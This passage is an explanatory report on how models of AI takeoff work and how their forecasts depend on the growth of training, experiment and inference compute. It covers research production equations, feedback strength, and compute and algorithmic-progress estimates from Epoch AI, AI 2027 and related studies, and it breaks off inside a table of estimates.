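# Why forecasts of AI takeoff are uncertain, and how they depend on the growth of compute

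## What a takeoff model is and what goes into it

An AI takeoff is a period in which progress in artificial intelligence speeds up because AI systems do much of the research that improves AI. People did that research for most of the field's history, but if AI systems take over a large part of it, better AI speeds up the research, which in turn improves AI further. This feedback loop could make AI far more capable than it is now in a short time, or it could gradually weaken and stop. A takeoff model is a set of equations or a computer simulation that uses assumptions about the inputs to AI research to forecast how fast a takeoff would go.

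Takeoff has no agreed start or end point. Tom Davidson, in a 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, measures it as the years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks (weighted by their economic value in 2020) and AI that could readily automate all of them. He calls the choice of 20% fairly arbitrary. Nick Bostrom's earlier book *Superintelligence* measures takeoff from human-level AI to superintelligence. Two forecasts can therefore give different lengths for takeoff just because they define it differently.

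Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill use the related term "intelligence explosion" for the rapid rise in capability that might follow once AI systems can design and build more capable AI systems. Their paper, *Three types of intelligence explosion*, distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, improves chip designs, or helps to produce more chips. Most takeoff models concentrate on software because, as Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) explain in *Takeoff Forecast*, a company can use a better algorithm almost at once, while a better chip design takes a long time to reach production at scale.

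### Effective compute and growth accounting

A modern AI system is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers. A company trains the network by running it on a large body of data while a program adjusts those numbers to improve its answers. Training consists of arithmetic, so we can measure its size by counting floating-point operations (FLOP). "Compute" is the general word for computing resources, and training compute is the amount used to train one model.

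More training compute generally gives a more capable model. So does better software, which here covers algorithms, data and training methods: it gets more capability from the same compute. Modellers fold the two into one quantity, effective compute:

$$E = S \times C$$

$C$ is training compute, and $S$ is software efficiency, the number of operations with old software needed to match one operation with today's software. In the Open Philanthropy report's example, one operation with 2025 software might match ten with 2020 software. A 2025 training run of $10^{25}$ operations would then be equivalent to one of $10^{26}$ operations with 2020 software.

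Effective compute treats every improvement in algorithms as equivalent to adding chips. Epoch AI, a research institute whose own model in *GATE* (2025) uses the same quantity, lists this as one of the model's weaknesses, because some improvements help a lot in a large training run and little in a small one. Effective compute also doesn't include data as a separate input.

Since $S$ and $C$ multiply, their growth rates add:

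$$g_E = g_S + g_C$$

Here $g$ is a continuous growth rate, the natural logarithm of the factor by which a quantity grows in a year. If training compute grows 4x a year and software efficiency grows 3x, effective compute grows 12x. Compute's share of that growth can be measured in doublings. Growing 4x takes two doublings and growing 3x takes about 1.58, so compute's share is 2 out of 3.58, or 56%, which is the same as $\ln 4 / \ln 12$. Economists call this kind of calculation growth accounting.

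The answer depends on the rate of software progress, and estimates of that rate differ. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates about 3.5x a year, which would lower compute's share in the example to 53%. In the older studies that Epoch AI cites in *GATE*, the compute needed for a given benchmark result halves every 9 to 16 months. That is equivalent to 1.7x to 2.5x a year, which would put compute's share between 60% and 73%. The split can also be calculated for a measure of capability such as the time horizon, the length of task (in skilled-human working time) that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a software share of 46% of the growth in time horizon, with a range of 31% to 71%, and attributes the rest to compute.

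Without the growth of compute, more than 56% of the progress might have been lost, because researchers use compute to find better software, and software might not have kept tripling without that growth. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* models algorithmic progress as driven by experiments on chips, and in its model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. The accounts attribute about half of the progress to compute, while in that model all of it depends on compute. Explaining how both can fit the same history requires an equation for where software progress comes from.

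### How research becomes software progress

Kokotajlo and Lifland sketch a typical month at an AI company. Most of the chips are busy with the next big training run, and teams of researchers share the remainder. Each team codes up its ideas, debugs them in tiny runs, tries the promising ones at a somewhat larger scale, and passes the survivors on until a few end up in the main training run. Two things go into this work, people's thinking and coding on one side and chips on the other. A common way to write it down is a research production equation:

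$$g_S = \theta \, L^{\alpha} K^{\beta} S^{-\phi}$$

- $g_S$ is the growth rate of software efficiency.
- $L$ is research labour, the thinking and coding that goes into AI research, whether people or AI systems do it.
- $K$ is experiment compute, the compute spent on trying out ideas, apart from the final training run.
- $\alpha$ (alpha) is the return to labour. At $\alpha = 0.5$, four times the labour doubles the growth rate. Modellers usually put it below 1, because researchers duplicate each other's work and some steps have to wait for others.
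- $\beta$ (beta) is the return to experiment compute, and works the same way.
- $\phi$ (phi) measures how much harder progress gets as software improves. At $\phi = 0.5$, once software is four times as efficient, the same research effort yields half the growth rate.
- $\theta$ (theta) is a constant that sets the scale. The modeller picks it so that the equation reproduces the pace of progress in some known year.

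Charles Jones introduced this form in growth economics in 1995 to explain why it took ever more researchers to keep productivity rising. Economists call a positive $\phi$ "fishing out", because researchers find the easy ideas first. A negative $\phi$ would mean each discovery makes the next one easier.

If labour and experiment compute both grow at steady rates, software growth settles down to a steady rate too:

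$$g_S = \frac{\alpha \, g_L + \beta \, g_K}{\phi}$$

When $\phi$ is positive, inputs have to keep growing to hold software progress at a constant pace. If both inputs stay fixed, progress continues, but each doubling of software efficiency takes $2^{\phi}$ times as long as the one before. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the version of this formula with researchers as the only input.

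The equation also assumes, optimistically, that enough labour $L$ can raise $g_S$ to any level even if $K$ stays fixed. Equations with a low elasticity of substitution (a measure of how easily labour can replace experiment compute) do not allow this. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates this elasticity in two ways and reaches opposite conclusions.

### Where the feedback enters

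Up to this point $L$ grows because companies hire people. In a takeoff it grows because AI systems do the work, at first only some of it. The Open Philanthropy report adapts a model of automation from growth economics to estimate the effect of partial automation. Suppose AI takes over half the tasks in a research project. The people who used to do them move to the other half, which then has twice as many people, and if AI keeps pace on its own half the project runs twice as fast. Automating a share $x$ of the tasks multiplies output by at least $1/(1-x)$, which is 1.25 for a fifth of the tasks and 4 for three quarters. Abundant AI labour raises output further, but the tasks that still need people limit this gain. Under Davidson's best guess for that limit, automating half the tasks could raise output at most eightfold.

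When AI can do every task, the size of the AI workforce depends on how many chips a company sets aside to run it and on how much work the software gets from each chip. So modellers commonly take AI labour as proportional to $S$ times the compute that runs it. This is a strong assumption (a trick that halves the cost of training need not double the amount of research an AI system does in a day), but it closes the loop. Put $S$ in the place of $L$, hold every kind of compute fixed, and the production equation shrinks to

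$$g_S \propto S^{\alpha - \phi}$$

Better software now acts on its own growth in two ways. It enlarges the AI workforce, with strength $\alpha$, and it uses up easy ideas, with strength $\phi$. The ratio of the two is the feedback strength:

$$r = \frac{\alpha}{\phi}$$

In words, $r$ is how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. The steady-state formula gives the same ratio. If $K$ is fixed and labour keeps growing exponentially, software efficiency doubles $\alpha/\phi$ times each time labour doubles.

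If $r = 1$, doubling the software also doubles the AI workforce, but ideas become twice as hard to find, so the next doubling takes as long as the last. If $r < 1$, each doubling takes longer than the one before, and progress slows down unless somebody adds compute. If $r > 1$, each doubling takes less time, so software progress accelerates even on a fixed stock of chips, which is called a software-only takeoff.

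Suppose, for illustration, that $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\phi = 0.75$. Then $r$ is 0.8 and each doubling takes about 11% longer than the previous one. If $\phi$ is 0.5 instead, $r$ is 1.2 and each doubling takes about 7% less time. Doubling times that shrink by a constant percentage add up to a finite total, so under the equation, software efficiency becomes infinite on a definite date. If the first doubling takes six months, that date is about seven and a half years away. The equation must break down earlier, when software nears its physical limits, but even under the equation an $r$ above 1 does not have to mean an explosion within months. The pace also depends on more than $r$. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\phi = 0.1$, $r$ is 2, yet each doubling still takes only about 7% less time than the previous one, because the change in doubling time depends on the difference between $\alpha$ and $\phi$,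 not their ratio.

Compute can enter a takeoff model in three places. It multiplies software in $E = S \times C$, it is used for experiments through $K$, and it runs the AI workers counted in $L$. A change in the supply of chips can affect takeoff in any of these ways, and models differ in how many of them they include.

### The main models and what they take as given about compute

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, which is behind the Open Philanthropy report, covers the whole economy. It treats effective compute as the product of algorithmic efficiency, operations per dollar and dollars spent, so the growth rates of these three factors add. In each time step, the model computes the effective compute of the largest training run, estimates how many tasks AI can do with it, adds the AI labour to human research, and updates all three factors. The mapping from effective compute to tasks is based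 on a guess that AI that can do every cognitive task needs about 10,000 times the effective compute of AI that can do a fifth of them.

Davidson sets part of the growth of compute by assumption. Once investors "wake up" to the value of AI, the share of the world's chips used in the largest training run triples every year until it reaches a cap, and world spending on chips doubles about every three years. The model calculates the rest of the growth from AI's effects, since AI raises economic output (and with it the money for training runs) and speeds up research on chips. Limited physical compute for experiments can slow software research. The model has no separate input for data, and it leaves out the delay between developing an AI system and deploying it.

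Epoch AI's *GATE* derives the path of compute from investment choices. An imaginary planner divides the economy's output among consumption, chips, hardware and software research, and other capital to maximize the value of present and future consumption. The supply of compute cannot jump, because costs rise steeply when the chip industry expands fast, chips wear out or become obsolete quickly, and there are physical limits on efficiency and heat. Software gains apply immediately to every chip in use, while hardware gains apply only to new chips.

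GATE also lets extra runtime compute substitute for training compute, within limits. At one plausible rate of substitution, a hundredfold increase in runtime compute has the same effect as a tenfold increase in training compute. GATE's software equation has the same form as the one above, but replaces $L$ and $K$ with a single input, research spending. This keeps the model tractable, but makes it of little help with a case that matters a great deal for takeoff, in which research labour becomes abundant and experiment compute does not.

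In the takeoff forecast behind *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland assume no increase in training compute. They list a series of milestones, from an AI system that can do the job of the best human coder in AI research to one that is far better than the best human at every cognitive task. They estimate how long people would need to get from each milestone to the next without AI help, with a fixed number of researchers and a fixed supply of hardware. They then divide that time by an AI progress multiplier, the factor by which AI speeds up software research, and let the multiplier rise between milestones. If people would need six years and AI made the work twelve times as fast on average, that step would take six months. They also account for diminishing returns and scarce experiment compute, but mostly within their estimates rather than as separate terms that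 a reader could change.

In 2025 the research organisation Forethought published a model by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden that is close to the bare equation of the previous section. It starts when AI has taken over AI research and follows the software loop from there, holding the stock of compute fixed. Its results depend almost entirely on $r$, on the initial speed-up, and on how far software is from its limits. Because compute is fixed, the model can't be used to estimate what new chips would add.

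In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, replaced its earlier forecast with the AI Futures Model, which reintroduces compute. The modellers supply a year-by-year projection of the leading company's compute, with growth that slows over time, and the model treats training, experiments and running AI workers as separate uses. It also divides research labour into coding and research taste, which is skill at choosing experiments and learning from the results. Extra coding labour helps less and less once a project is limited by a shortage of chips, while better taste gets more out of each experiment. Because the compute projection is an input, faster AI progress in the model does not lead to more chip purchases, whereas in Davidson's model and GATE it does.

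### Wrong numbers and wrong equations

A forecast from any of these models can be wrong because its inputs are wrong. Nobody has measured $\alpha$ or $\phi$ for research that AI systems carry out, so modellers fit them to past data or guess. To handle this uncertainty, modellers usually run a Monte Carlo simulation, as the Open Philanthropy report and the *AI 2027* forecast both do. They draw each uncertain input at random from a range, run the model, and repeat this many times. The spread of the results shows how much the forecast depends on the inputs. The ranges are partly opinion, and Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge in a December 2025 disclaimer that theirs rest substantially on intuitive judgement.

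The equations may also be wrong, which is called model uncertainty. Drawing more random numbers doesn't reduce it, because every run of the simulation uses the same equations. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives an example. Growth could depend on the number of researchers raised to some exponent (a power law) or on the logarithm of that number. Suppose both are set so that 1% more researchers gives about 0.75% faster growth today. With 10% more researchers, the power law gives 7.4% faster growth and the logarithm 7.1%, and no historical record of AI research is clean enough to distinguish the two. But research labour might rise a thousandfold in a takeoff, and then the power law gives growth 178 times as fast as today, while the logarithm gives growth about six times as fast.

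The same problem affects $r$, and the growth of compute is central to it. In the earlier example, software efficiency triples every year while compute quadruples. Suppose experiment compute also quadrupled each year and research labour grew by 50% a year (an invented figure). If labour alone produced the software progress, the steady-state formula gives an $r$ of 2.7, far into the range where progress accelerates by itself. If labour and experiment compute contributed with equal exponents, it gives 0.6, and a software-only takeoff fades. Both assumptions reproduce the past perfectly. Separating them would require a period in which the growth rate of either experiment compute or research labour changed while the other's did not.

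## Why the growth of compute is an uneven trend

The worked examples so far assumed that compute grows 4x every year without a break. A commonly quoted figure for the real trend comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated in November 2026. It estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4x to 6x. The difference between those rates compounds, so four more years of growth would multiply compute by 256 at 4x a year and by about 1,300 at 6x.

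Even if 5x a year is exactly right, it is a trend fitted to six years of scattered data. Compute may not have grown 5x in any one of those years, and other uses of compute may have grown at different rates.

### Which compute is growing, and how fast

Companies publish very little about how they divide their compute between training, experiments and running AI systems, so outsiders can estimate a company's total compute better than the share that goes to each use. They measure the total in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing power.

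OpenAI is the only leading developer to have disclosed its total data-centre power over several years. It had 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), converts these figures into about 103,000, 386,000 and 1.7 million H100 equivalents (H100e). Computing power grew faster than electricity use because newer chips do more work per watt.

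In 2025 about half of this compute went to inference (serving users) and about half to research and development (R&D). R&D had the larger share in 2024, and Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's compute that year went to experiments. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives a rough estimate, based on press reports, that OpenAI's spending on R&D compute rose from $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, or 1.8x. If a dollar bought 49% more computing each year, Epoch AI's average for chip purchases since 2023, R&D compute grew about 2.7x.

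Compute for running agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks, here mostly coding) has grown much faster, from almost nothing. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day by mid-August, at the prices outside customers pay. Epoch AI estimates in its *Data Insights* that this spending has recently doubled about every month. By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were putting in 3.1 workdays for every human workday, up from less than one before June.

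*Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) summarises an Epoch AI estimate of worldwide growth since 2022. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page has newer figures, including one for the capacity to run agents, which depends on memory and communication between chips as well as raw arithmetic.

| What is growing | Growth per year | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5x | since 2020 | Epoch AI, November 2026 |
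| OpenAI's total compute | about 4x | end of 2023 to end of 2025 | Epoch AI, September 2026 |
| OpenAI's compute for R&D | roughly 2.7x | 2024 to 2025 | calculated from Epoch AI, September 2025 |
| Agent use by OpenAI's researchers, in dollars | doubling about monthly | mid-2026 | Epoch AI, October 2026 |
| World capacity for running agents | 4.6x | latest year | Epoch AI, November 2026 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | 2.5x | since 2024 | Epoch AI, October 2026 |
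| Total AI compute in the world | 3.3x | since 2022 | *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months*, January 2026 |

The last two rows differ partly because one counts only new chips while the other counts all chips, and partly because they start in different years. Quarterly additions grew about 6x in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and a fit that starts in 2024 excludes that surge. Four more years of growth at 3.3x a year would multiply compute by 119, compared with 39 at 2.5x a year. If sales keep growing at 2.5x a year, the total will eventually grow at that rate too.

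The choice of series also affects the feedback strength $r$. In the earlier example, experiment compute grew 4x a year, and $r$ was 0.6 when labour and experiment compute contributed equally. With 2.7x in place of 4x, the same formula gives 0.8. One company's spending over one year is a poor basis for a parameter, but a modeller who uses the 5x training trend for experiment compute is probably overestimating its growth.

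### Jumps and dips

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably took less compute to train than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. A language model learns to predict text in pretraining, then learns to follow instructions and solve problems in post-training. Pretraining used to take about 100 times as much compute as post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to get better results from additional post-training, and Epoch AI estimates that a developer could then cut pretraining about tenfold and still get the same performance. In its example, the cost of pretraining falls from $200 million to $20 million, while post-training stays at $2 million. OpenAI could have used the new methods on a model as large as GPT-4.5, but this would have taken more time, data and experiments than it could spare.

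GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because software had improved. Growth accounting treats training compute and software as separate contributions, but a company decides how much compute to use for a training run after looking at what its software can do. Developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5, because the experiments used more.

Other companies' models show the same gap. In the two and a half years after GPT-4 came out, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute, whereas growth of 5x a year would have meant 56 times. The 5x trend line follows the models that used the most compute, which were not always the most capable. If someone sets the growth of $C$ to 5x a year in a forecasting model and compares the output with each year's best benchmark scores, the compute and the scores belong to different AI systems.

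Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to need more compute than GPT-4.5, because post-training compute was growing so fast that it would soon match pretraining compute. Outsiders have no official figure to check this against. In July 2026 the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still that of Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI), at about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. Informal estimates for newer closed models have appeared on the forum LessWrong. *My picture of the present in AI* suggests about $10^{27}$ FLOP for Mythos, which Anthropic released in spring 2026, and *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* uses $1.3 \times 10^{27}$ for a model that is probably Mythos 5. The first estimate is based on hardware, since 200,000 H100 chips running for three months at 40% of their peak speed perform about $1.3 \times 10^{27}$ operations. Anthropic has confirmed neither the number of chips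 nor the length of the run, and doubling either would double the estimate.

Some of the older data points are also weak. In its list of large models, Epoch AI estimates the compute for Claude 3 Opus from the model's benchmark scores. This is a reasonable way to fill a gap, but the estimate can't then be evidence that compute predicts benchmark scores.

The growth of data centres is uneven in a different way, because each new site adds a large block of compute at once. Epoch AI has tracked the largest single site since xAI's Colossus 1 took the record in September 2024 with 100,000 H100e. Amazon, Microsoft and Meta sites have held the record since, and it stood at 760,000 in May 2026. That is a doubling about every seven months, or 3.3x a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found slower growth in an earlier period, with a doubling every nine months, or 2.5x a year. xAI's Colossus 2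 was due to take the record in July 2026 with 1.1 million, and by November Epoch AI put it at 1.5 million. Epoch AI's June list has no larger site until October 2027, when a Google site should reach 2 million. Two more sites should reach 3.5 and 3.7 million by the following January. Anyone who measures growth between late 2026 and September 2027 may therefore find that the record has stalled, even though it is projected to more than double a few months later.

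### The argument from lead times

In 2025 Epoch AI argued that companies' compute would soon grow more slowly. Investors don't know how much AI will earn, so they won't pay for a thousandfold expansion all at once. They are more likely to pay for a tenfold one and see how the products sell before deciding about the next. But each expansion takes longer to build than the last. A company can rent a few thousand chips within days. Buying tens of thousands takes about half a year, and building a $3 billion data centre takes one to two years. A very large data centre, or a power plant to supply it, takes two to three. An expansion costing around $300 billion may need new chip factories, which take four to five years to build. Epoch AI's best guess was that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time.

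OpenAI then had over $15 billion worth of compute, which was growing about 2.2x a year. At that pace, its compute would be worth $1 trillion around 2030. Accounting for longer lead times, Epoch AI put the date at around 2035.

The delay adds up to five years, even though $1 trillion is less than two tenfold increases from $15 billion, because each step adds its own delay. We can reproduce the date by assuming that each 2.2x step takes one year, plus another year for every tenfold increase already made. Growing from $15 billion to $150 billion then takes 4.4 years instead of 2.9, and growing from there to $1 trillion takes 5.8 years instead of 2.4. Later in the same article, Epoch AI gives the extra lead time as eight months and says that four months is plausible. In this calculation, eight months would move the date to about 2034 and four months to about 2032.

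Growth in 2026 has so far been faster than this argument implied. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) puts OpenAI's planned spending on compute for the year at $50 billion, about three times the 2025 figure, so growth has sped up from 2.2x. Construction has also gone faster than the 2025 article predicted. The article gave late 2029 or 2030 as the opening date for Meta's Hyperion data centre, but Epoch AI's dashboard now projects 3.7 million H100e there by January 2028. *Scaling of AI training runs will slow down after GPT-5*, an earlier forum post, had also predicted that land rules, energy and construction times would hold back growth.

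This is only an early test. The $50 billion is a planned figure that OpenAI's president gave in testimony, and at that scale companies are still waiting for data centres, not new chip factories. OpenAI forecasts that it will have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 GW, its power capacity will grow 2.5x a year, slightly less than the 3x a year from 2023 to 2025.

Companies have also avoided long lead times by renting existing chips. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. This gave Anthropic more compute quickly but did not add to the world's supply.

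Renting can't go on indefinitely, and Epoch AI bases a new argument for a slowdown on this in the 2026 article. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Suppose they have 20% and their compute grows 4x a year while the world's grows 3x. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that they can grow only as fast as the world does. For them to keep growing 4x a year, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth. I find no similar way around this limit, because no company's share can exceed 100%.

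### What could bend the trend

Money is the most discussed limit on the growth of compute. Epoch AI expects capital spending on AI to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page, the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they have to borrow, raise money from investors or draw on savings. The Information, in an article about a panel of three cloud companies, calls capital the primary bottleneck and cites an estimated cost of up to $50 billion per gigawatt. But Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

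Prices support Epoch AI's view, at least for 2026. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the cost of renting AI chips used to fall by about 30% a year but rose by about 30% in four months. Rents would be unlikely to rise like that if customers were short of money. Revenue could still make compute grow faster or slower than the trend. Anthropic's annualised revenue went from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and spending plans for later years depend on similar growth.

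Physical shortages seem to matter more at the moment. In *Is the AI compute crunch here?*, Alderson blames most data centre delays on shortages of power, chips, memory and construction workers. Power shortages have not stopped the largest sites from growing. The capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and a gigawatt site takes about two years to build. As evidence of the memory shortage, Alderson cites a common type of computer memory whose price rose from $110 to $415 between May and December 2025, though this evidence is indirect because AI chips mostly use another type. Running agents takes a lot of memory, so the 4.6x growth in capacity for running them suggests that the shortage had not yet slowed growth much by late 2026.

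Chip factories could still raise output quickly in 2026. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 800,000 in the third quarter, 65% more than in the second. Their combined computing power doubled to the equivalent of 2 million H100s, because the newer chips were also more powerful. For comparison, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made one to two million H100s in all of 2024.

New chip designs make growth irregular even when factories expand steadily. The 49% yearly gain in computing per dollar is an average. Computing per dollar barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth in chip sales has slowed further since 2024, but they are not statistically significant. They may only reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had not booked any sales of its next chip, Rubin, by July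 2026.

Export controls have so far affected who gets the chips more than how many there are. Since 2022, 72% of AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page gives a median estimate that the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips was smuggled into China through 2025 despite the controls, about a third of the country's compute, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Forecasters need to account for the controls when predicting the growth of a Chinese company's compute, though they can mostly ignore them for a leading American company.

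An earthquake, blockade or war that stopped TSMC's factories in Taiwan would almost stop the growth of the world's stock of AI chips. Existing chips elsewhere would keep working, but Epoch AI estimates that a new advanced factory takes four to five years to build. No such interruption happened in the years used to estimate the 5x trend, so its confidence interval of 4x to 6x doesn't account for one. It also doesn't account for a decision by companies or governments to pause training.

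### What forecasters assume after 2028

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that the world's stock of AI compute will grow 2.25x a year, from 10 million H100e in early 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. Better chips contribute a yearly factor of 1.35, and making more of them contributes a factor of 1.65. Epoch AI's estimate of about 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 is close to that path.

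The *AI 2027* timelines forecast halved the yearly growth factors for the years after 2028, to 2.35x for compute and 1.5x for algorithms. Halving the continuous growth rates instead would have given factors of about 2.2x and 1.7x, so the forecast assumes slightly faster compute growth and considerably slower algorithmic growth than that method would. One of the forecasters later called the post-2028 factors quick guesses and doubted that better estimates would change the median forecast much.

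A critic of *AI 2027* objected that spending would stop growing much more abruptly than the forecast assumed. At the growth rates in *AI 2027*, OpenAI would spend about $183 billion on R&D in 2028, more than all the venture capital invested in business software worldwide in 2024. If investors refused to pay that much, AI that needed the compute forecast for 2027 might still arrive on time, but AI that needed the compute forecast for 2028 might not arrive until the mid-2030s. The forecasters expected a gentler slowdown, because AI nearly that capable should already be earning a lot of money. Revenue and spending in 2026 fit their view better. Wherever the limit on spending turns out to be, though, AI that needs slightly more compute than it allows could still be delayed by years.

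Training runs will also reach a practical limit on their length. They have been getting about 1.4x longer each year, and Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates that they could last a full year by around 2029, with a 90% interval from 2026 to 2036. Much longer runs seem unlikely. If runs stopped getting longer, growth in training compute would fall from 5x a year to about 3.6x, unless companies added chips faster. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* already assumes a similar rate for 2026 to 2028, with training compute growing 15x in two years, or about 3.9x a year.

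Epoch AI's dashboard describes the current trends as likely to continue through 2030, but its 2026 article on companies' shares of compute calls the growth unsustainable "unless the world fundamentally changes soon". The article doesn't predict a sudden stop, since chips would keep improving and even constant spending would add to the stock of compute for years.

The differences between these assumptions compound. Over the four years after 2028, training compute would grow 625-fold at 5x a year, about 170-fold at 3.6x and about 30-fold at 2.35x. If companies spent the same amount on training every year and only the chips improved, by 49% a year, training compute would grow about fivefold.

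## How much past software progress depended on growing compute

In any of these projections, slower growth in compute would limit training runs. It could also slow software progress, if finding improvements or benefiting from them takes ever more compute. To judge how likely that is, researchers have measured how fast software improved in the past and, more recently, trained old and new kinds of model side by side.

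### Measuring software progress in compute

To measure software efficiency, researchers fix a level of performance, such as a benchmark score, and compare the training compute developers needed to reach it in different years. If the least compute any model used to reach a score fell from 9 units in 2023 to 3 in 2024, software became three times as efficient in that year. Researchers call this ratio a compute-equivalent gain. Better data also raises this ratio, so the usual name, "algorithmic progress", is a little misleading.

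One way to estimate the yearly rate of software progress is to find the models that reached each performance level with the least training compute, plot that compute against their release dates and fit a line. Few models with known training compute reach any given level, so a single unusual pair of models can produce an absurd result. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. Compounded over twelve months, that would be a gain of $5^{12}$, or about 244 million times, per year. Anson Ho gives this example in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), an Epoch AI review of the evidence that presents his own views.

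The other way is to fit one equation to many models, with performance depending on compute and release date. If later models perform better than their compute predicts, the difference counts as software progress. This method uses more of the data, but such equations often assume that every developer has equally good software at any given date. The estimate of software progress is too low if the companies with the most compute also have the best software, because part of the software's effect is then attributed to compute, and too high if developers with little compute have the best software. Parker Whitfill calculated that this bias could have inflated the growth rate in one of Ho's own papers up to ninefold, which Ho calls potentially devastating.

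### Estimates from 1.6x to 60x a year

The usual figure of 3x a year comes from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, which covers pretraining from 2012 to 2023. Ho now gives its 95% confidence interval as 1.5x to 64x. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the rate at 2x to 6x a year, citing a single 2024 study. Other sources also give estimates near 3x or 4x, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three of them. One is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive and another is based on falling prices, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

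Newer estimates tend to be higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many benchmarks into one scale of capability, estimates about 6x a year, with a range of 2x to 50x across model families. A simpler statistical fit in the same paper gives 20x. Comparing individual models directly gives 2x to 400x, with a median of about 10x, but the researchers consider that method quite unreliable because they had so little data for it.

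The highest estimate measures how quickly developers catch up with a result already achieved. In *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, Scher (2025) fitted a line for each of a dozen performance levels, using models from 2023 to 2025. The slopes ranged from 2.1x to about 30,000x a year, with a median of 16x and a mean of 57x when levels with better data were given more weight. A critic replied that such a wide spread showed that the method was unreliable. When Scher left out two models that the critic thought had distorted the result, the weighted mean fell to 44x and the median stayed at 16x. Scher expected 20x for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

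Catching up is easier than leading because a small model can learn from the outputs of a larger one, which is called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of a larger model's performance and used 3% of its training compute. But someone has to train the larger model first, so part of the catch-up rate depends on growing compute at the frontier. A forecaster who applied the catch-up rate of 16x or 60x to a leading company would be including reductions in compute that a leader can't achieve.

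In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) separate the progress that all developers share from lasting differences between companies. Across 809 models, shared progress came to 7.5x between early 2023 and late 2024, or about 3.5x a year. They conclude that compute explains 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier, but this share depends on which models they compare. The compute of the best model in their data grew almost 5,000-fold in that time, from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, while growth of 5x a year would have been about 14-fold. Either Llama 2 was far below the frontier of its day or the estimate for GPT-4.5 is too high. If we combine their 3.5x a year for software with 5x a year for compute, compute's share of the growth is 56%, the same as in the simple growth accounting at the start.

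Ho's best guess is that software efficiency has grown 10x a year, including post-training, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. He is uneasy about this estimate because it implies that DeepSeek-V3's software is about a million times as efficient as that of GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, and the two models' algorithms don't look different enough for that. He suspects that much of the gain came from better data.

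Patel and Han (2026) tested this idea in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took a published model recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models from scratch on the combinations, using up to $10^{19}$ FLOP. At that scale, six years of better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and six years of better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Together they reduced it by a factor of about 15, or 1.57x a year. At 3x a year, the reduction over six years would have been 729x.

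Part of the shortfall comes from the study's design. Patel and Han graded their models on fairly easy multiple-choice questions, left out synthetic data and post-training, and used only one recipe for each year. They also expect some improvements to help only in larger models.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Range | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3x | 1.5x to 64x | pretraining, 2012 to 2023 |
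| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6x | 2x to 50x | mostly pretraining |
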